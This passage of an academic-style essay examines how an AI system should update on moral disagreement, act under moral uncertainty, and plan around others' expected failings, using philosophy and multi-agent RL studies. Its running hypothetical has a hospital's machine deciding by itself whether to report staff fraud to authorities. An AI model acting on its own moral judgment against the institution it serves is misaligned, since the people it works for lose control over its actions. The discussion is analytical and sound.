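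| Why she stayed silent | Her view of the duty | Observer's confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| She puts loyalty first | There is none | 0.63 |
| She thinks reporting goes beyond duty | There is none | 0.63 |
| She thought the bills were honest | Unknown | 0.80 |
| She was afraid | There is one | 0.90 |

The rise to 0.90 follows from the same rule as the fall to 0.63, though it may look too convenient for the observer. *Conciliating to avoid moral scepticism* argues that only people who treat disagreement as a threat to their moral beliefs are entitled to treat agreement as support. Elga's view would also recommend 0.63 for two independent judges who are right 80 and 70 percent of the time. If the physician were right 80 percent of the time too, she would be a peer, and the observer's confidence would fall to 0.5.

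Usually the observer won't know why she was silent. Suppose, as in the earlier example of inverse planning, that she has a 0.9 chance of staying silent if she disagrees with the rule and a 0.6 chance if she agrees but is afraid. Her silence lowers the observer's confidence in the rule only slightly, from 0.80 to 0.77. If she then asks for a binding rule, which is eight times as likely if she is weak-willed, the observer's confidence rises to 0.88. Signs that distinguish weakness from disagreement are therefore also indirect evidence about the rule.

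Mistakes about motives can add up. If three physicians stay silent out of fear and the observer recognizes the fear in all three cases, its confidence that reporting is a duty rises to 0.98. If it mistakes their fear for considered disagreement, its confidence falls to 0.24, and it will probably abandon a rule that all three accept.

### Testing the assumptions

The result depends heavily on the physician's reliability, which nobody can measure. If she is right 60 percent of the time, her dissent lowers the observer's confidence in the rule to 0.73, and if she is right 90 percent of the time, to 0.31. At 50 percent, her dissent leaves that confidence unchanged. Below 50 percent, her dissent raises it, reaching 0.90 if she is right 30 percent of the time. Elga accepts that if a friend has been wrong often enough about related issues, her disagreement should make you more confident.

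The calculation for three physicians also assumes they formed their opinions independently. If three loyal physicians all took their view from the same head of department, they count as one dissenter, and the observer's confidence should fall only to 0.63, not to 0.24. Kelly quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that philosophers of his generation trained at Oxford mostly accepted a distinction about truth and meaning, while those trained at Harvard mostly rejected it. Cohen couldn't believe this was an accident. Kelly concludes that when students hold a view because their teachers did, their numbers add little evidence.

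Agreement is also weaker evidence when both agents got their view from the same source. The observer took its rule from the American Medical Association's guidebook. If the frightened physician learned the rule from the same book and never questioned it, her agreement adds almost nothing, and the observer should stay close to 0.80. The rise to 0.90 may be less justified than the fall to 0.63, since a physician who rejects the official rule is more likely to have thought about it for herself. A language model that learned its ethics from human writing would have this problem with almost anyone who agreed with it.

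Rationalisation is another difficulty. A physician who stayed silent out of fear may later persuade herself that silence was right, whether or not it was. Suppose half of all physicians would defend their silence afterwards regardless of the truth, and the rest judge the question with 70 percent reliability. Hearing such a defence should then lower the observer's confidence only to 0.75. Like Aksel's father, the physician has a stake in the answer, which is a reason to discount her opinion without assuming that she is wrong. What she said about reporting before she saw the bills would be better evidence.

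The observer has to apply this discount evenly, because a physician who did report also has a motive to believe that reporting was right. Ben Sherman argues that supporters of gender equality and same-sex marriage can disregard most of their opponents as dogmatic or biased. Cosker-Rowland objects on similar grounds that many supporters are dogmatic too.

### If there are no moral facts

A person can be 70 percent reliable about a duty only if there is a correct answer. Christensen leaves purely moral disputes out of his discussion of politics because it is unclear whether moral judgments state facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* describes a simple form of subjectivism in which moral judgments only report the speaker's attitudes. If Jane says that eating meat is wrong and Eric says it is permissible, both can be right. On this view, the loyal physician's dissent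 would be evidence only about her attitudes. A common objection is that this theory turns real moral disagreements into merely apparent ones.

Someone who rejects moral facts can still keep much of the argument. Vavova notes that many disputes that seem moral are really about ordinary facts, such as whether the death penalty deters crime. If the loyal physician thinks that a private warning stops fraud more often than a report does, she could be right about that whether or not there are moral facts. The observer can also be unsure what its own values imply, or what the people it serves would endorse after reflection. A person with similar values could be reliable about those questions, so her dissent could reveal a mistake. But dissent from someone with very different basic values only shows that she wants something else, and isn't evidence that the observer has made an error.

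### From divided confidence to a choice

A machine that is 0.63 confident of a duty still has to act. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, discuss Alice, who can spend £20 on dinner or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts, but not how much she owes to distant strangers. By default, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the option with the highest *expected choiceworthiness*. Each moral theory $T_i$ gives an option $a$ a score $CW_i(a)$ for the strength of the reasons to choose it, and Alice weights these scores by her confidence in each theory:

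$$EC(a) = \sum_i P(T_i)\,CW_i(a)$$

Suppose a machine that works for the hospital finds the false bills itself and is unsure whether it has a duty to report them or whether loyalty comes first. The first two columns of numbers are invented scores. The other three show the weighted totals at different levels of confidence that reporting is a duty.

| Option | Score if reporting is a duty | Score if loyalty comes first | Total at 0.63 | Total at 0.80 | Total at 0.90 |
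|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report to the authorities | 100 | 0 | 63 | 80 | 90 |
| Talk to the colleague privately | 60 | 100 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| Say nothing | 0 | 70 | 26 | 14 | 7 |

If the machine's confidence that reporting is a duty is 0.80, it should report. If it then learns that a loyal physician dissents after careful thought, its confidence falls to 0.63 and a private conversation scores highest, even though the machine still thinks reporting is probably a duty. If it learns instead that the physician kept quiet out of fear, it should still report.

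The method requires the two theories to share a scale, and it isn't obvious how to construct one. Doubling the loyalty scores would make the private conversation best even at 0.80, with no dissent. Some theories only rank options, without measuring how much better one is than another, so they provide no scores to average. MacAskill and colleagues depart from their default where the expected value isn't well defined, and for theories that only rank options they draw an analogy with voting.

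Cosker-Rowland discusses a stricter principle, that an act is impermissible if the agent isn't justified in believing it permissible. For example, a police officer at a shooting range shouldn't fire if, for all she knows, a cleaner is walking behind the targets. The officer can comply by not shooting, but if a machine had serious doubts about both reporting and staying silent, the principle might forbid everything it could do.

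### Terms that dissenters can accept

The machine may have a moral reason to compromise even if dissent doesn't change its confidence. People who have to live with its decisions can reasonably ask for a justification that makes sense from their own point of view, and the machine's confidence doesn't provide one. A machine with the opposite ethics could be equally confident, so if confidence were enough to justify overriding people, both machines would be justified in doing so, even though at least one of them would be wrong. This argument is about how to treat people who disagree, so it doesn't depend on whether they are reliable or whether there are moral facts.

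Suppose the hospital's machine routinely has to handle suspicious bills. It could send each case straight to the authorities, which the loyal physician would consider a betrayal. She might accept a procedure that gave her colleague a week to explain the bills or repay the money before the machine reported him. The machine could copy the records first so that he couldn't destroy them. It would still rank immediate reporting higher, but it would give up fairly little for a rule that more of the staff could support.

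A compromise may be unfair to people who are affected by the fraud but have no say in the terms. The insurer's customers pay for the false bills, and a procedure that satisfied every doctor could still be unfair to them. The colleague who sent the bills shouldn't get a veto, since his objection probably comes from his interest in the money. Software like Jiminy can combine stakeholders' arguments, but someone still has to decide who the stakeholders are.

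The reason for a person's silence also affects which concession makes sense. The frightened physician already accepts the duty to report, so weakening that duty for her sake would accommodate a moral view she doesn't hold. A safe way to report would help her more.

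## How should a system plan when it expects others to choose worse?

An anonymous reporting line helps the frightened physician because whoever set it up expected people like her to be afraid. Planning around other people's failings seems sensible, but philosophers have argued for decades about whether people may also plan around their own.

The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, best known from Jackson and Pargetter's *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986). A journal invites the professor to review a friend's book, which is clever but hard to follow. He could review it better than anyone else, so the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, which is the worst outcome. His procrastination is a vice rather than a compulsion, since nothing prevents him from writing the review. If he declines, someone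 else will write a passable one.

*Possibilists* say he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. *Actualists* say he should decline, because what would happen if he declined is better than what would happen if he accepted. Let $a$ be his choice today, $b$ what he does later, and $V$ the value of the two together. If $\hat b(a)$ is what he would in fact do after choosing $a$, the two views recommend the choice that achieves

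$$\text{possibilism: } \max_a \max_b V(a,b) \qquad \text{actualism: } \max_a V\bigl(a,\hat b(a)\bigr)$$

Suppose that accepting and writing the review is worth 10, declining is worth 6, and accepting without writing is worth 0. A possibilist compares 10 with 6 and tells him to accept, while an actualist compares 0 with 6 and tells him to decline.

### What he could do and what he would do

Possibilism implies that the professor ought to accept as long as he could write the review, even if he won't and the consequences would be disastrous. The same reasoning looks odd when only the agent's own interests are at stake. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a nervous flyer would buy a plane ticket and then not board the plane, and most people would tell him not to buy it. Possibilists reply that the professor has two kinds of duty.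 Unconditionally, he ought to accept and write the review, but given that he won't write it, he ought to decline.

Actualism excuses people because of their own vices. If a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, actualists have to say that he ought to kill one today, even though he could easily kill nobody. Baker discusses a less extreme case in *Knowing Yourself*. Sarah can prevent an explosion at a power plant by holding down a lever, but there is a spider on it. If she tries, fear will make her give up and run, and everyone will die. If she presses the alarm and leaves at once, half the staff will survive. Baker thinks she can't justify letting half her colleagues die by pointing out that she would otherwise have chosen to let them all die.

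In Baker's view, both objections succeed because ordinary morality contains three principles that conflict:

1. If you know that you would do wrong in some situation, you have a decisive moral reason to avoid it, provided that you sacrifice nothing more important.
2. Acting on a decisive moral reason is justified.
3. A wrong act does not become justified because you would otherwise freely do something worse.

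Jackson and Pargetter tried to keep both verdicts. They held that the professor ought to decline when the options are just "accept" and "decline", but ought to accept and write the review when the options are whole courses of action over the following weeks. He can't do both, but he can still avoid doing wrong. If he accepted and wrote the review, it would no longer be true that he wouldn't write it, so he would have no duty to decline. This view is consistent, but it leaves open how he should answer the invitation.

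On other views, what the professor ought to do depends on what he controls *now*. Holly Goldman revised her own actualism along these lines in 1978, and Douglas Portmore later developed a version called *securitism*. Roughly, a course of action is an option today only if he could form an intention today that would lead him to carry it out. If he plans to accept and then let his friend down, but would write the review if he decided to, he ought to accept and write it, because his bad intention doesn't excuse him. But if he would put the review off whatever he decided today, even after sincerely resolving to write it, he ought to decline. Similarly, a physician who will lose the resolve to report by Monday should give the invoices to a friend on Sunday.

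Securitism still excuses people whose vices are stubborn enough. Jacob Ross illustrates another problem with the example of Sally, who has an excellent character that kidnappers are going to corrupt. Whatever she resolves today, she will kill at least one person five years from now, although she will be able to refrain then. According to securitism, killing exactly one person is permissible as part of her plan today, but forbidden on the day itself. Ross wants a theory on which she ought to kill nobody, both now and then. A planning system could avoid the problem by storing the killing as a forecast, which it may use to prepare, and never as a permission. *Moral Obligations* keeps parts of both original views by distinguishing two moral "oughts".

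### When someone else will fail

Suppose a safety system at Sarah's plant can't reach the lever but knows that she will run from the spider. It should tell her to press the alarm. If Sarah decided to press the alarm because she expected to run, she would be using her own future choice as an excuse. The system can rely on the same prediction without making an excuse, because it doesn't choose whether she runs.

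Possibilists can agree that it is sometimes best to advise someone to take the worse option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a friend whom Professor Procrastinate asks whether he should agree to write a review. She can't write it for him, so the best she can do may be to tell him to decline. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, accepts that this advice would be false and compares the case to dealing with a child who always does the opposite of what he's told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right. A machine that people rely on for honest advice can do better, at least with adults, by saying that the professor ought to accept and write the review but should decline if he isn't going to write it.

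The case for possibilism therefore weakens when the later choice belongs to someone else. The possibilist formula picks the best $b$ because the professor can pick it too. A planner can't pick another person's action, so it has to predict it:

$$\max_a \sum_b P(b \mid a)\,V(a,b)$$

Here $P(b \mid a)$ is the probability that the other person does $b$ if the planner does $a$. Using probabilities also avoids assuming that there is already a fact about what a free person would do. *Probabilism* offers a solution to the original dispute for people who reject that assumption.

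Suppose the hospital's machine finds the false bills and knows that a physician has seen them too. Her report would be more useful than the machine's because she can testify about the patients. The machine can report at once, leave the reporting to her, or wait a week and report if she hasn't.

| Plan | Value if she reports | Value if she stays silent | Expected value at 0.3 | at 0.6 | at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
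| Report at once | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Leave it to her | 100 | 0 | 30 | 60 | 5 |
| Give her a week, then report | 100 | 50 | 65 | 80 | 52.5 |

If a physician has a 0.3 chance of reporting a fraud, the machine should give her a week to do so. If it can also offer her an anonymous line, the reason for her past silence matters. The line might raise the chance to 0.6 if she is frightened but leave it at 0.05 if she is loyal. The machine should then wait if she is frightened and report the fraud itself at once if she is loyal, even if both kinds of physician have kept quiet about the same number of frauds.

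The machine's plan can also change how likely the physician is to report. If she finds out that the machine will report anyway, she may leave it to the machine, as some doctors surveyed by DesRoches and colleagues had left reporting an unfit colleague to someone else. If this lowers her chance of reporting from 0.3 to 0.1, giving her a week is worth only 55, and the machine should report at once.

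### Expecting the worst

A pessimistic forecast can make itself come true. In the game called the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. With typical payoffs, each gets 5 if both hunt the stag and 2 if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4. For a hunter who thinks the other will go for the stag with probability $p$,

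$$EU(\text{stag}) = 1 + 4p \qquad EU(\text{hare}) = 2 + 2p$$

Hunting the stag is the better choice only if $p$ is above one half. Two hunters who prefer the stag but expect each other to hunt hares will both hunt hares, and each will then think their forecast was correct.

The hospital's machine could make the same mistake even without a rival. If it always reports at once because it expects the physician to stay silent, it never finds out whether she would have spoken. At a forecast of 0.1, giving her a week scores only 5 points lower than reporting at once, so it may be worth doing occasionally to test the forecast.

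Expecting the worst of the physician can also wrong her. Copying the records in case she stays silent takes nothing from her, but suspending her because physicians like her usually stay silent would punish her for something she hasn't done and might never do. Baker points out that we predict each other's behaviour all the time and still regard each other as free. A planner can also predict what she will do and still treat her as free, if its precautions leave her a real chance to act better than it expects.

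The worry that actualism rewards vice applies here too, because if the planner makes concessions to anyone it expects to behave badly, people gain by seeming likely to behave badly. The colleague who sent the false bills might get easier terms by threatening to destroy the records. A planner may also start to excuse its own wrongs. If it is allowed to do wrong whenever it expects someone else to do worse otherwise, a pessimistic enough forecast will justify almost anything. So it needs limits on its own conduct that don't depend on how badly it expects others to behave.

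### Duties after a broken duty

"Report if she hasn't" is a duty that applies only after someone else has failed in hers. The physician's own duties had this form in the earlier example of Chisholm's paradox. With $O$ for "it ought to be that", $r$ for reporting and $t$ for telling her colleague that she has reported him, its four statements are:

$$O(r) \qquad O(r \to t) \qquad \neg r \to O(\neg t) \qquad \neg r$$

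In standard deontic logic these statements contradict one another, and giving the conditionals the same form doesn't help. If the second duty is written as $r \to O(t)$, it follows from the fact that she doesn't report, because this logic counts any "if" statement with a false condition as true. If the third is written as $O(\neg r \to \neg t)$, it follows from $O(r)$ alone. But $O(r)$ also implies $O(\neg r \to \text{she burns down the hospital})$, so the formula can't express what she should do after failing to report.

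The usual remedy is to rank the possible situations. $O(q \mid p)$ then means that $q$ holds in the best situations in which $p$ holds. For the physician, the ranking from best to worst might be:

1. She reports and tells him.
2. She reports and doesn't tell him.
3. She stays silent about the fraud and says nothing to him.
4. She stays silent about the fraud but tells him that she has reported it, so he destroys the records.

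This gives $O(r)$, $O(t \mid r)$ and $O(\neg t \mid \neg r)$ without contradiction. It leaves open when someone may drop the condition and treat $\neg t$ as her unconditional duty. If she may do so as soon as it is true that she won't report, she can escape one duty by intending to break another, which is also the objection to actualism. If nobody may ever drop the condition, a planner has no instructions once something has gone wrong. A reasonable compromise is to drop it once the planner can no longer prevent the failure. The physician can still report until the deadline, so staying silent before then doesn't release her. The machine can't make her report, so it may act on its backup duty once she has missed the deadline.

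Michael McKinsey's 1979 theory extends this to a series of duties. Suppose Ben has three buttons, which kill one, two and three people respectively. He could press none, but he presses the third. McKinsey's theory implies that he broke a duty to press nothing, a duty to press the first if he pressed any, and a duty to press the second if he did neither of those. A planner could use such a list to choose its next-best option. An observer could also use it to tell a small failing from a terrible one, which the judgment process of Cointe and colleagues can't do.

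The choice of logic can settle part of the ethical dispute without anyone noticing. As Nair (2021) explains in *Deontic Logic and Ethics*, it is a theorem of standard deontic logic that

$$O(a \wedge b) \to O(a)$$

The standard logic implies that if the professor ought to accept and write, then he ought to accept. Jackson and Pargetter deny this, so an engineer who builds a planner on that logic has rejected their view. Some philosophers think logic should stay neutral between ethical theories, but Nair argues that logic and ethics must be judged by the same evidence. Either way, the engineer should know which theories the software rules out.

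### Cooperating with whoever else is cooperating

When each agent predicts what the others will do and then makes its own best choice, the group can end up worse off than it needs to be. Donald Regan illustrates this in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) with two people, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button. If both push, the result is worth 10. If neither pushes, it is worth 6, and if only one pushes, it is worth nothing. When neither pushes, each is doing the best thing given what the other does, but together they could have had 10.

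Regan proposes that each person should cooperate with whoever else is cooperating, to produce the best result possible given what the non-cooperators do. Whiff first has to find out whether Poof is willing to cooperate. If so, they should both push. If Poof is unwilling and won't push, Whiff shouldn't push either. In effect, Regan's rule treats the cooperators' choices as open, as a possibilist would, and everyone else's as fixed, as an actualist would.

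Cooperators are hard to identify, since each has to recognise the other and expect to be recognised in turn. Trust scores like those of Boissier and colleagues might help, but a score based on past conduct would exclude the frightened physician. She shares the machine's aim and would agree to a joint plan, but might drop out when her turn came. She fits neither of Regan's two groups well, but a planner could count her as a cooperator and give her a part she can manage, such as confirming dates anonymously. The loyal physician rejects the aim of reporting, but might cooperate reliably on a plan that begins with a private warning.

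### Learning agents with different morals

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when simple programs with different ethics deal with one another. Each learned by trial and error to increase its reward, which depended on its ethics:

- The selfish agent's reward was its own points.
- The utilitarian agent's reward was both players' points added together.
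- The deontological agent lost 5 whenever it defected against a partner who had cooperated in the previous round.
- The equality agent's reward was higher the closer the two players' points were.
- The kindness agent gained 5 whenever it cooperated.
- The mixed agent's reward combined equality and kindness.

Every pair played three games for 10,000 rounds each, and the researchers repeated this 100 times. The last column shows how often the selfish agent ended up defecting while a utilitarian, deontological, kindness or mixed partner cooperated.

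| Game | Both cooperate | Cooperates alone | Defects alone | Both defect | Selfish agent exploits partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 100% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 56–57% |
| Stag hunt | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | up to 43% |

Those four types always cooperated with one another. In the stag hunt, the selfish agent exploited them and got 4 points per round when it could have had 5. All the agents acted at random at first, and against a random partner both choices are worth 3 on average, so the selfish agent may have settled on hunting hares before its partner became reliable.

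The equality agent protected itself from the selfish one in the prisoner's dilemma by defecting in every run. But it also exploited the other moral agents in 15 to 20 percent of runs, though much longer training slowly eliminated this. Two equality agents defected against each other half the time, because equal losses met their goal as well as equal gains did.

An earlier paper, Lerer and Peysakhovich's *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017), describes agents that prepare for bad behaviour without assuming it from the start. They begin by cooperating, try to avoid being exploited, and try to return to cooperation afterwards.

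In a second study, *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) let the agents choose their partners. They left out the mixed agent and added four antisocial types with the opposite aims, such as one that tried to minimise the total points. They formed nine populations of 16, each with eight agents of one type and one of each of the others. In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent saw everyone's last move, picked a partner and played a prisoner's dilemma.

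Cooperation was highest, at about 70 percent, where most agents were utilitarian or kind. It was only about 60 percent where most were deontological, although the deontological agents themselves cooperated almost every time. They preferred aggressive partners, who then exploited them, because their rule penalised them only for defecting against someone who had just cooperated. Choosing partners who had just defected made the rule nearly impossible to break. This resembles the norm avoidance that Alcaraz describes, except that these agents harmed themselves. They earned the fewest points of any type, while the antisocial agents they chose did especially well.

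The fault was in the deontological agents' rule, not their planning. Their reward didn't include their game points, and by their own standard they often did very well. But the rule covered how to treat cooperators without giving the agents any reason to avoid partners who would exploit them.

Selfish agents mostly learned to defect. The main exception was in populations where most agents cared about equality. There the selfish agent cooperated almost 40 percent of the time, about as often as the equality agents did, so the values of the surrounding agents can change how an agent behaves. But none of these agents modeled the others' ethics. They saw only the last move, so they couldn't have distinguished a partner who defected on principle from one who defected by mistake.

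Language models can take in more about a situation, such as what a game is supposed to represent. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) had models play a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a common fund. Some versions presented the choice as one about protecting privacy, producing goods cleanly or reporting honestly under a contract, and some added a risk that the agent would not survive. Every model cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game. This may be partly because players can contribute some of their money to a fund but can't partly cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. The researchers therefore also calculated scores that counted only full contributions as moral. A planner that has seen a model cooperate in one game would still need a separate forecast for the other.
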